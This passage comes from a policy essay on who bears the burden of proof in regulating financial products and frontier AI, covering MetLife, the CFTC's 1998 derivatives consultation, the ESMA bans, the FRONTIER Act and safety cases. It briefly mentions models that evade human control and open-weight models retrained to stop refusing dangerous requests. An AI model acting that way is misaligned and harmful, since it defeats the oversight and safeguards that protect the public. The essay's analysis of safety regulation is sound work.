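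The second case concerned a single company. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators headed by the Treasury secretary. FSOC can place a large financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. In December 2014 it chose MetLife, a life insurer, for this supervision. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the decision.

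Collyer found that FSOC had departed from its own guidance without explaining why. In the guidance, FSOC had said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. Instead, it assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered what would happen next. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that sided with MetLife, complains in its account of the case, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, that FSOC never considered how plausible such distress was. The guidance also defined a threat as damage severe enough to hurt the wider economy, but FSOC described how losses might spread without estimating their size.

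FindKnowDo's *D.C. District Court Calls FSOC's Review of MetLife's Status "Fatally Flawed"* quotes the judge as saying that FSOC had also "purposefully omitted any consideration of the cost" to MetLife. Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* summarises her reasoning that a regulator cannot tell whether its decision does significantly more harm than good if it does not know the costs.

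The government argued in its brief (FSOC, 2015) that the law required neither an assessment of vulnerability nor a cost-benefit analysis. There is a good argument for leaving out the probability that a company will fail. The insurer AIG had the highest possible credit rating until 2005, and almost anyone estimating its chance of failure would have put it close to zero. Three years later the government had to rescue it. But if a regulator always assumes the disaster, almost any very large company will qualify. In the leaded petrol case, the D.C. Circuit had offered a middle course, in which a small probability is enough if the harm would be grave. FSOC could have made that argument, but it would have had to say roughly how small the probability was.

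The government appealed and then dropped the case in 2018 under a new administration. FSOC wrote both requirements into its guidance in 2019 and removed them in 2023.

### The 1998 consultation on derivatives

In 1998 an American regulator asked for evidence about the fast-growing market in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Congress stopped it from acting on the answers. Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, gives the example of a company that has borrowed at a variable interest rate and fears that rates will rise. To fix its borrowing costs, it can sign a swap, in which it pays another firm a fixed rate and receives a variable one. If it uses an exchange instead, a clearing house guarantees the deal. In a privately negotiated or "over-the-counter" deal, the company bears the risk that the other firm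 will fail.

Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. American law generally required futures to trade on regulated exchanges, and swaps closely resembled futures. In 1993 the CFTC had exempted privately negotiated swaps between financially sophisticated parties, but kept its rules against fraud and manipulation.

By mid-1997 the main types of over-the-counter derivatives had a face value of $28.7 trillion, up 154% since the end of 1994. Face value exaggerates the money at risk, because the parties usually exchange only payments calculated from it. The market value was about 3% of face value, or $860 billion. Losses had grown too. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, had counted 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives. Merrill Lynch had agreed to pay $400 million to Orange County, California, which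 had gone bankrupt after losing money on derivatives.

In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (May 1998), the CFTC asked whether the 1993 exemptions still made sense. It asked who was using swaps, how traders learned prices, whether anyone could use swaps to manipulate commodity markets, and whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records or report their trades. It said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and would consider evidence for looser rules as well as tighter ones. The exemptions stayed in force, and any new restriction would need another consultation and apply only to future contracts.

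Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt publicly expressed "grave concerns" about the CFTC's consultation. Their main argument was about legal certainty. If swaps were legally futures, a swap that fell outside the exemption was an illegal contract, and a firm that lost money on one might refuse to pay. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, a report for Congress (Jickling, 2003), explains that a court ruling that swaps were futures might have made trillions of dollars in contracts unenforceable. On this view, the CFTC could unsettle the market just by asking questions. The three officials also feared that trading would move abroad.

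At a House hearing that July, Greenspan (1998) went further in *The regulation of OTC derivatives*, calling regulation of private deals between professionals unnecessary. He argued that speculators could not corner the supply of dollars as they can a grain harvest, and that professionals protected themselves, for example by insisting that dealers have a credit rating of A or higher. He acknowledged that no widespread fall in prices had tested their skills since 1994 and expected losses to "mushroom" in the next downturn, but he still saw no reason to doubt the market's stability.

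*Testimony of Richard R. Lindsey* (Lindsey, 1998) gave the SEC's view that "a convincing argument has not been made" for considering a large new scheme of regulation. The SEC was asking the CFTC to prove that rules might be necessary before gathering evidence on whether they were. Born also wanted evidence, in her case that the consultation had disrupted the market. Her staff had looked for signs of disruption and found none, and nobody had sent her data showing any. She also quoted Greenspan, who had said on the day the CFTC approved the consultation that nobody would know how vulnerable the system was "until we have it really tested".

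The three officials asked Congress for a temporary halt and a study. The U.S. Treasury draft would have barred the CFTC from proposing or issuing any rule restricting exempt swaps while the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the four agencies, studied the market for up to a year. Born pointed out that the halt would apply only to the CFTC. She also recalled that in March Rubin had turned down a joint study of sales practices in this market and had said that each agency would decide its own role.

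The CFTC's consultation was still open when Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998 and when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with derivatives of more than $1 trillion in face value, almost collapsed in September. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together fourteen banks and securities firms, which put $3.6 billion into the fund. Comments to the CFTC were due on 13 October, after two extensions, the second announced in CFTC (1998). That month Congress imposed the halt for about six months.

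Senator Richard Lugar and his House counterpart had also asked the Working Group for recommendations. One of the two chairmen later told a U.S. Senate hearing that the request followed the Russian default and the fund's near-collapse, and that the CFTC had seemed ready to regulate on its own. Those events were a good reason to learn more about the market, but Congress responded by settling the market's legal status.

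Born left the CFTC in June 1999. That November the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which included the new CFTC chairman, unanimously advised Congress in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) to exclude most financial derivatives between sophisticated parties from the law the CFTC enforces. The group promised to keep monitoring whether new rules were necessary. But Congress did not require traders to report their deals, so the group would have to rely mainly on surveys and on what banks told their supervisors.

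Congress largely followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which it passed in December 2000 as part of a large spending bill. The Act replaced the temporary halt with a permanent exemption from the law the CFTC enforced, covering financial derivatives between institutions, companies and wealthy individuals. It also barred the SEC from most regulation of swaps based on securities. If the CFTC later found a problem, it would have to go back to Congress before it could act.

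### Did the missing rule matter in 2008?

AIG had sold credit default swaps on mortgage securities. It received regular payments and promised to compensate the buyers if the securities went bad. When the mortgage market fell and AIG's own rating dropped, its customers demanded cash collateral that AIG did not have. The government rescued it in September 2008 and eventually committed about $180 billion. One of Greenspan's safeguards had made the problem worse, because customers had trusted AIG's excellent rating instead of asking for more collateral at the start.

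In 2011, the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the financial crisis, concluded that over-the-counter derivatives "contributed significantly" to it (quoted in Rusch, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*). Credit default swaps encouraged investors to buy securities backed by very risky loans, because investors could insure against losses. The swaps also let firms build "synthetic" securities, which were bets on mortgages that other people owned. The commission added that regulators could not see where the risks lay. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the New York Fed was still trying to learn about the bank's exposures from more than 900,000 derivatives contracts.

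In *Deregulation*, Born (2011), by then a member of the commission, called deregulation a major cause of the crisis. Peter Wallison, another member, instead blamed government housing policy in *Dissenting Statement* (Wallison, 2011), and argued that the inquiry had found no evidence that derivatives spread the crisis from firm to firm. He wrote that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of credit default swaps, and that Lehman's failure to meet its derivatives obligations caused no other firm significant losses. Hennessey (2011), in a *Dissenting Statement* on behalf of three commissioners, attributed AIG's failure partly to ineffective regulation and supervision, but thought "too little government" was too broad an explanation for the crisis.

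Wallison's point about Lehman is strong, but the absence of losses from AIG is weaker evidence because the government paid AIG's customers in full. Nobody can observe what those customers would have lost without the rescue.

The CFTC also probably would not have prevented the crisis if Congress had left it alone. Born had not proposed a rule. Interest rate and currency contracts made up 98% of the market at the end of 1998, and credit default swaps, which later brought down AIG, were still a small business. The majority found that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it, so the CFTC might not have used its power either. There is better evidence that a duty to report trades, one of the options in Born's consultation, would have shown regulators years earlier how much protection AIG was selling. Congress imposed such a duty in 2010, along with central clearing for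 many swaps.

The officials who opposed Born were right that legal doubt could damage the market, but Congress could have removed that doubt by declaring existing swaps valid, without stopping the CFTC from writing rules for new ones.

### Europe's temporary bans

Unlike the CFTC in 1998, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) can restrict a financial product across the EU if the product raises a significant concern about investor protection, existing EU rules do not address the concern, and national regulators have not done enough. The restriction lasts up to three months and expires unless ESMA renews it. Shearman (2018) reports that ESMA first used the power in 2018, on binary options and contracts for differences.

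A binary option is a bet that pays a fixed sum or nothing. Suppose a client stakes €100 on the euro rising in the next five minutes. If the euro rises, the client gains €80, and if it falls, the client loses the €100. If both outcomes are equally likely, the client loses an average of €10 per bet (0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 100 = −10). The firm selling the option often takes the other side, so it profits when the client loses. A contract for differences lets a client bet on price movements with mostly borrowed money.

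National regulators had studied clients' accounts and found that 74–89% of retail accounts lost money on contracts for differences, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per client, depending on the country. They also found consistent losses on binary options. ESMA cited the products' complexity, the conflict of interest and, for binary options, the built-in negative return. It banned the sale of binary options to retail clients from 2 July 2018 but only restricted contracts for differences, for example by limiting how much clients could borrow.

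The loss figures were persuasive because firms sold binary options as investments and the payouts explained the losses. A regulator who knew the payouts and the odds could have calculated the average loss before any client bought an option. The loss figures alone would not justify a ban, since most people who buy lottery tickets also lose.

EU law allows ESMA to restrict a product as a precaution before a firm has sold it to anyone, provided the same conditions are met. In 2018, however, ESMA acted against products that had been on sale for years, so its case shows little about how much evidence would be enough for a product with no customers.

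ESMA renewed its ban on binary options three times, and EUFIMAR's *ESMA Decisions* lists the decisions. At the first renewal, ESMA narrowed the ban by exempting options on which clients could not lose money and some longer-term ones that came with a full prospectus. JD Supra's *EU Ban Relating to Binary Options* (2018) explains that once an EU measure expires, member states may impose their own. Most national regulators did so, and ESMA let its ban end in July 2019.

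The three-month limit kept the burden of persuasion on ESMA, which had to justify the ban again at every renewal. It also let ESMA correct the ban's scope quickly. But frequent reviews take staff time, and a ban that may soon expire gives firms a reason to wait it out. ESMA found that some firms were encouraging retail clients to register as professionals, whom the restrictions did not cover, and that firms outside the EU were approaching European customers.

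### Approval before sale

Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, proposed in *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013) that a government agency should have to approve any new financial product before it could be sold. The agency would ask whether people were likely to use the product more for insurance or for gambling, and would approve it only if it was socially useful. If the agency was unsure, the product would stay off the market, as with medicines.

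Posner and Weyl based their test on an old rule of insurance law, under which you can insure your own house against fire but not a stranger's. A policy on a stranger's house would create a new risk instead of reducing one you already have, and would give you a reason to hope for a fire. Under their test, a credit default swap would be useful to a bank that had lent money to the company the swap covers, but a gamble for a fund that had lent nothing. The agency would compare the two kinds of use.

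Hedging and gambling are hard to separate, though. An airline that wants to fix its fuel costs needs someone to take the other side of the deal, often a speculator. If the agency counted every speculator as a gambler, it could reject products that airlines need. It would also have to predict who would buy a product before it went on sale, and a company can't test a swap on 1,500 volunteers as it can a drug. Firms could alter a rejected contract slightly and apply again, much as chemical companies replaced bisphenol A with bisphenol S.

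Approval might also miss dangers that depend on scale. The first interest rate swaps would probably have been approved, because companies used them to control their borrowing costs. The risk to the financial system came later, when a few firms held enormous numbers of contracts with one another. To catch that, the agency would need to keep collecting data after approving a product and be able to withdraw the approval.

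The idea has an American precedent. From the mid-1970s until 2000, an exchange that wanted to offer a new futures contract had to show the CFTC that the contract served an economic purpose, such as hedging. The Act that freed swaps from regulation also ended this requirement, and exchanges can now list a new contract by certifying that it complies with the law.

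## Choosing the starting rule for AI

Legislators who need a starting rule for AI can borrow one from chemicals, medicines or finance. These are the main options.

| | What companies may do meanwhile | Who produces the data | Who loses if the data are unclear | Error the rule risks more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals already in use, US | Keep selling | Mostly the regulator, which can order tests | The regulator | Missed danger |
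| Chemicals, EU | Sell once they have registered safety data | The company | The regulator for a restriction, the company for an authorisation | Missed danger for a restriction, false alarm for an authorisation |
| New medicines | Run trials, but not sell | The company | The company | False alarm |
| Shares offered to the public | Sell after disclosing the risks | The company | The investor | Missed danger |
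| Risky financial products, EU | Sell until ESMA imposes a ban of up to three months | Regulators | ESMA, at every renewal | Missed danger |

### How well AI fits the existing rules

These rules work best when the regulator knows exactly what the product is, has a test that stays valid, knows what harm to look for and can reverse a mistake. AI only partly meets these conditions.

Medicines are the easiest product to define because a company applies to sell one drug at stated doses for a stated illness, and patients later take the same pill that the company tested. Chemicals are harder, since one solvent can have 53 uses. An AI developer can change what a model does after release by giving it new tools or letting customers train it further on their own data. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on the most powerful models, would therefore require a new report after a "substantial modification",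 such as a significant new feature or the release of the model's weights. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write criteria for telling substantial changes from minor ones. Speed is also a difficulty, because EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical, while leading AI developers release a new model about every eight weeks.

The FDA has judged drugs by controlled trials since the 1960s, and the results of a sound trial from 1990 are still useful to doctors. AI test results go out of date much faster, because a reassuring result for one model may not hold for the next.

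Regulators already know what to look for in AI-assisted fraud or fake nude images, but the FRONTIER Act concerns harms on a larger scale than anyone has yet seen from AI. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have helped someone make or release a weapon (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber), committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.

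The definition excludes information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere, so it measures marginal risk, the risk that a model adds. But "elsewhere" does not include other foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data), so a developer could not defend a dangerous model by pointing out that last year's model gave almost as much help. Otherwise, ten successive models could each add a little risk without any of them meeting the definition.

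Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on whether the developer offers the model as a service on its own servers or publishes the weights.

Before release, an AI system is like a new medicine because nobody knows much about its effects. But AI lacks the fixed product and settled test that let the FDA decide whether to approve a medicine.

### What the proposals of 2026 would require

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed American proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored it with four colleagues, and Obernolte's office describes it as part of a broader framework called the Great American AI Act. Senate negotiators have been working on a separate draft, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade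 Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called for new law on frontier AI.

Legislators can choose among four starting rules, and some proposals combine them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use.

| Starting rule | What the developer may do meanwhile | Who must show what | Who loses if the evidence is unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
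| Approval before release | Test, but not release | The developer must persuade a regulator that the model is safe enough | The developer | China's rules for public chatbots |
| Duty to present a safety case | Release after filing the case or, in a stricter version, after a regulator accepts it | The developer must argue from evidence that the model is safe for a stated use | The developer if a regulator must accept the case, otherwise the public | British rules for offshore oil platforms |
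| Government power to block | Release unless the government objects | The government must show that the model is dangerous | The government | FRONTIER Act emergency orders, Senate draft |
| Publication duties alone | Release with a published report | The developer must publish its test results but need not persuade anyone | The public | FRONTIER Act duties for smaller developers |

The FRONTIER Act places more duties on larger developers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report by the day it releases the model, covering intended uses and the results of any risk assessments. A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and earned more than $50 million, must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay an outside auditor to check each year that it does. A company with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion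 in revenue must also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough.

The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. The FDA similarly weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects, but it has trial results for both. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $100 billion. If it has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, its expected damage is $50 billion and it passes, but at 15% it fails. Nobody can yet confidently tell a 5% risk from a 15% one.

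A bad assessment would not automatically stop a release. The verifier reports to the developer and the government at least every six months, and the developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommended corrections. Future regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

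The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A final order requires written findings and lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding based on current facts, much as ESMA had to justify its bans every three months.

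The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal procurement rules, which use the same phrase for suspending contractors, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The secretary would also avoid one of the burdens that defeated EPA's asbestos ban. An order must describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, but the secretary does not have to try that action first. Developers could fairly object that the secretary may choose the officer who hears the case, and that courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order follows.

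The FRONTIER Act requires developers to produce much of the evidence, but the government must persuade others that a model is dangerous. This gives officials more information than EPA had under TSCA, but it relies on their willingness to act. Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill also overrides closely related safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). If a secretary refused to act, a state could not respond by requiring independent certification before release.

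The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. The bill will expire unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The Senate draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had cancelled a session to amend and vote on AI legislation but said he might hold another.

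If a law lets officials block AI models, its effect will depend heavily on what happens when they don't decide in time. The law could require developers to wait for approval, as drug makers must now, or let them release a model if officials don't object by a deadline, as the American drug law of 1938 did. An understaffed agency would stop almost every model under the first rule and almost none under the second.

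In its report of 18 November 2026, the Commons committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable, developers do not have to provide safety evidence before release, and the government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment. The AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator, and the committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

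The missing powers depend on one another. If developers had to submit evidence but ministers could not stop a release, a dangerous model could still go on sale. Ministers who could stop a release but had no right to evidence would be in much the same position as EPA in 1976. Ministers would also need a definition of acceptable risk, so that developers would know what their evidence had to show.

Someone also has to decide which models the rules cover. In September the committee published questions for AI companies in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), including whether firms should decide if their own models are powerful enough to need independent testing. The FRONTIER Act would instead base that decision on training computation and company size. These criteria are harder to manipulate than a firm's own judgment, but they could miss a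 dangerous model from a small developer.

A rule that applies only at release would miss what happens earlier. In a 30 November exchange with the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, reproduced in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister read from a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute. The institute told him that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that evidence shows this is speeding up development. The committee listed weak controls on training and internal use as a separate gap, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover both.

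Ministers do not have to accept the committee's recommendations, but by convention they reply within two months. Byrne thought Burnham had taken up many of the report's principles, but in early December the government still opposed a British law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the government wants to agree international safeguards during its G20 presidency in 2027, while keeping the option of acting before those talks end.

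### How a safety case works

Safety cases come from industries in which a single accident can kill many people. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required every offshore operator to write a safety case identifying the major hazards and explaining how it controls them. An operator cannot run a platform until the safety regulator accepts its case. Platforms differ too much for the regulator to set one test for all of them.

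A developer might write a safety case to show that its hosted model will not help a novice make a pathogen. The simplest argument is that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, with test results as evidence. In 2025, several developers could no longer make that argument because their tests could not rule out such help. Such a developer has to show that its safeguards would work. For example, it could argue that a filter blocks dangerous requests, that the company closes the account of anyone whose request the filter blocks, and that experts tried to get past both safeguards and failed.

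Suppose the filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, and a novice needs five answers to succeed. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five requests get through is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But a trick that gets past the filter once may work every time, and then the chance is 1%. Because the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the misses are independent, a good safety case states that assumption so that a reviewer can test it.

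A bad safety case hides its assumptions. In 2006 a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors and officials had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, but it failed to deal with the fire hazard. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that they had treated the work as a paperwork exercise, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe. An AI developer that has released many models without disaster could easily make the same mistake, especially if it writes its own safety case and nobody outside the company checks it.

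### Would a duty to prove safety be a ban?

Critics object that there is no accepted test of whether an AI model is safe. A drug company knows before a trial roughly what result will be enough, but an AI developer does not. A regulator who applied the duty strictly would have to refuse every model, while one who applied it loosely would be approving models by guesswork. Either way, the largest companies would cope best because they can afford the longest negotiations.

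The critics are right that testing alone cannot prove safety. By the rule of three, a developer would have to test its model on about three million realistic dangerous requests without a failure to rule out a rate of more than one harmful answer per million. But a ban would cause the harms that Wardell found in American drug regulation, and would affect many more users.

Supporters of a duty can reply that a legal requirement can come before the test for meeting it. In 1962 Congress required proof that drugs work, but FDA did not define an adequate trial in its regulations until 1970. This precedent is weaker support for their case than it seems, because researchers had been running controlled trials since the 1940s. Congress was requiring wider use of an existing method, and AI developers have no equivalent method.

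China shows that a country can require pre-release checks without halting AI. Companies there generally have to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public, and they have released many chatbots under these rules. Under a technical standard from 2024, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. This test is designed for offensive or politically forbidden content. Because it allows up to 10% of answers to be unacceptable, it can't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

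A better reply is to narrow what the developer has to prove. A regulator could require a safety case for a few named dangers, from a few of the largest developers, for one way of releasing the model. The FDA similarly does not require proof that a drug is safe for everyone in all circumstances. If the safety case was weak, the regulator could allow a limited release to vetted users. The critics' objection would then apply only where a developer could neither show that its model lacked a dangerous ability nor explain how it would control that ability.

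The lack of a test also does not settle who should lose when the evidence is unclear. If a developer cannot prove that a model is safe, the government may be equally unable to prove that it is dangerous. A rule that required proof of danger before restricting a model would then permit everything in practice.

Danger is easier to prove than safety, because one successful laboratory attack shows that a model can cause harm, while even a thousand failed attempts do not rule it out. For hosted models, this favours putting the burden of persuasion on the government, provided that its experts can test the models themselves and act on what they find. Without those powers, the government could not meet that burden.

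Independent testing needs money and staff too. According to Business Quarter, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, likened testing before release to safety assessment in aviation and medicines. She also compared the more than £2 trillion that the world spends on AI each year with the £80 million that Britain gives its AI Security Institute. Much of the £2 trillion presumably goes on data centres, so the institute does not need a comparable budget, but £80 million would not pay for an agency like FDA. FDA shortened its reviews by charging companies fees, and AI regulators could do the same.

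### Why published weights may need a different rule

The case for letting the government act after release is much weaker when the developer publishes its model's weights. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but it cannot bring back copies that strangers have already downloaded. The bill treats the release of weights as a modification that may require a new report. However, the developer can publish that report on the same day as the weights, so the government's best chance to intervene could pass before officials have read the evidence.

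Publishing a model's weights also rules out part of the safety case. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filter, and the developer cannot cut off their access by closing an account. People can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can then argue only that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and it has to show that this remains true after attempts to retrain the model.

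Wrongly refusing to let a developer publish a model's weights is easier to correct than wrongly allowing it, since the developer can publish them a few months later. Economists have known since the 1970s that waiting has extra value when a choice is irreversible and better information is coming. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that publishing its weights would bring $1 billion in benefits if it is harmless and cause $5 billion in damage if it is dangerous. Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = $0.4 billion on average, which seems to favor publishing.

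Suppose the company first offers the model as a hosted service for three months, and the delay reduces the benefits of publishing by a tenth. If those three months reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, the company publishes only a harmless one, and the average value rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = $0.81 billion. If they reveal nothing, the value falls to 0.81 − 0.5 = $0.31 billion. With these numbers, waiting is better than publishing immediately if it would expose a dangerous model more than 18% of the time. The case for delay therefore depends on someone using the time to test the model.

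OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2. It published progressively larger versions from February to November 2019, and by the end it had found no strong evidence of misuse. If GPT-2 was a false alarm, as Casado argues, the harm was a nine-month wait for the full model. The wait mattered to researchers, who use published weights to study models in ways a hosted service does not allow. It would matter more today, when businesses also rely on published weights to keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier.

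One country can control only some of these releases. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more open-weight models, and that firms outside Britain's jurisdiction make most of the advanced ones. A British rule on publishing weights would bind few of the companies that publish them. An American rule would bind more, but it would become less useful whenever a foreign developer published an equally capable model. Blocking a similar American release would then protect almost nobody, but the developer could not use this as a defence under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill measures marginal risk without counting what other foundation models already provide.

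## Setting the level of proof from the cost of being wrong

A starting rule determines which side loses when the evidence is unclear, but a regulator still has to decide how convincing the evidence must be. That should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. A rule that costs little and could prevent an enormous loss needs less evidence than an expensive rule that could prevent only a small one. The difference can be calculated with a short formula.

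### The break-even probability

Suppose a rule costs *C*, and a harm that may or may not happen would cause a loss *L*. Few rules work perfectly, so this one would remove only a share *r* of the loss. If the harm has probability *p*, the rule saves *p* × *r* × *L* on average. It is worth having when that saving exceeds the cost:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *rL* gives

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

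The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the probability of harm above which the rule is worth its cost.

In a hypothetical case, a government is considering a $200 million safety rule for one class of AI systems. If the class is dangerous, it will cause $20 billion in damage, and the rule would prevent 25% of that, or $5 billion. The rule breaks even if the chance of danger is 4% ($200 million divided by $5 billion). An official who puts the chance at 10% should adopt the rule, even though it is 90% likely to be unnecessary, because the country gains $300 million on average (0.1 × $5 billion − $200 million).

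A British deposit dispute is decided on what is "more likely than not". This 50% threshold makes sense because a wrong decision costs either the landlord or the tenant the same £300. A regulator who applied it to the AI rule would be treating the rule as if it could save only twice what it costs, when it could save 25 times as much.

Opponents can dispute the other numbers too. If the rule would prevent only 1% of the damage, it could never save more than its own cost, and no evidence of danger would justify it. Doubt about whether the rule works can therefore matter as much as doubt about the harm. The cost may also be much higher than the compliance bill. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks" because regulation would slow progress that brings extraordinary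 benefits. If the rule in the example also delayed benefits worth $10 billion, the break-even probability would be above 200%, which is impossible. McGinnis's argument is strong against a rule that halts development but much weaker against a duty to test and report.

American agencies already use a version of this calculation. They must generally show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, but they often cannot put a figure on the benefits. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2024), Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, recommends break-even analysis for such cases. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts one of his examples. A project would bring $60 million in benefits and cost $55 million, but would also kill a thousand sea otters. Officials should stop it only if an otter is worth at least $5,000. They only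 have to decide whether an otter is worth that much, just as the official with the AI rule only has to decide whether the danger is more or less than 4% likely.

Sunstein makes the same recommendation in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, in reply to critics who think financial regulators know too little to weigh costs and benefits. In the dispute over shareholders' candidates, for instance, the SEC could have calculated how much company performance would have to improve to cover the rule's costs. The court might still have wanted evidence that an improvement of that size was likely.

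### What a lack of reports proves

Opponents of a rule often point out that nobody has reported any harm. The more likely reports would be if the class were dangerous, the more their absence should lower the official's 10%.

Imagine 1,000 classes of systems like the one in the example, 100 of them dangerous, and assume that safe systems never produce reports of harm. If a dangerous class has a 20% chance of having caused documented harm by now, 20 of the 100 have done so and 80 have not. Together with the 900 safe classes, that makes 980 classes without reports. The chance that a given one is dangerous is 80 in 980, or about 8.2%, which is still high enough to make the rule worth having.

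Now suppose a dangerous class had a 90% chance of causing documented harm by now. Only 10 dangerous classes would remain among the 910 without reports, so the chance that one of the 910 is dangerous would fall to about 1.1%, and the rule would no longer be worth its cost. With these figures, a clean record justifies dropping the rule only if a dangerous class had more than a 62.5% chance of causing documented harm by now.

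A lack of documented harm is a good argument for waiting in some cases. GPT-2 is one, because years of mass-produced spam or propaganda would have left traces. For biological weapons, a clean record is very weak evidence of safety, because the first documented harm could be a catastrophe. AI-assisted scams fall in between, because victims exist but nobody counts them systematically.

A period without reported incidents is stronger evidence of safety when incidents are more likely to be recorded. If a duty to report raised the chance that an incident is documented from 20% to 90%, a developer with a clean record could cite that record to argue against further rules. Developers who expect their systems to prove safe therefore have a reason to support such a duty.

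### When waiting is worth it

The case for delaying the release of a model's weights rests on reasoning that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published in 1974. Arrow and Fisher's example was whether to develop a piece of wild land. Waiting has extra value only if new information could change the decision and arrives before the loss becomes irreversible.

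Suppose a one-year study would show for certain whether the class of AI systems is dangerous. A government that waits for it pays for the rule only in the 10% of cases where the danger is real. In those cases it gains $5 billion minus the rule's $200 million cost, or $4.8 billion. That averages $480 million across all cases, compared with $300 million from adopting the rule now. But some of the damage may become unavoidable during the year. If that share exceeds 36% of the damage the rule could have prevented, the government does better to adopt the rule immediately.

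Regulators gain nothing by waiting for a study that cannot change their decision, however good the study is. If the most reassuring possible result would lower the estimated chance of danger from 10% to 6%, and the rule's break-even point is below 6%, they would adopt the rule either way.

The comparison also depends on how easily the government can undo the rule. The figures above assume that adopting the rule commits the government to spending the whole $200 million. Suppose instead that the rule costs $20 million a year for ten years, and that the government repeals it after a year if the study finds no danger. Adopting now is then worth $462 million on average, and waiting is better only if less than about 4% of the preventable damage becomes unavoidable during the wait.

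Many rules are hard to repeal. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and the FDA approved no more foods for irradiation until the 1980s. Congress required a warning label on saccharin from 1977 until 2000, long after scientists had begun to doubt that the sweetener caused cancer in people. Irreversible rules and irreversible harms can both be reasons to wait for more information, and the larger loss should carry more weight.

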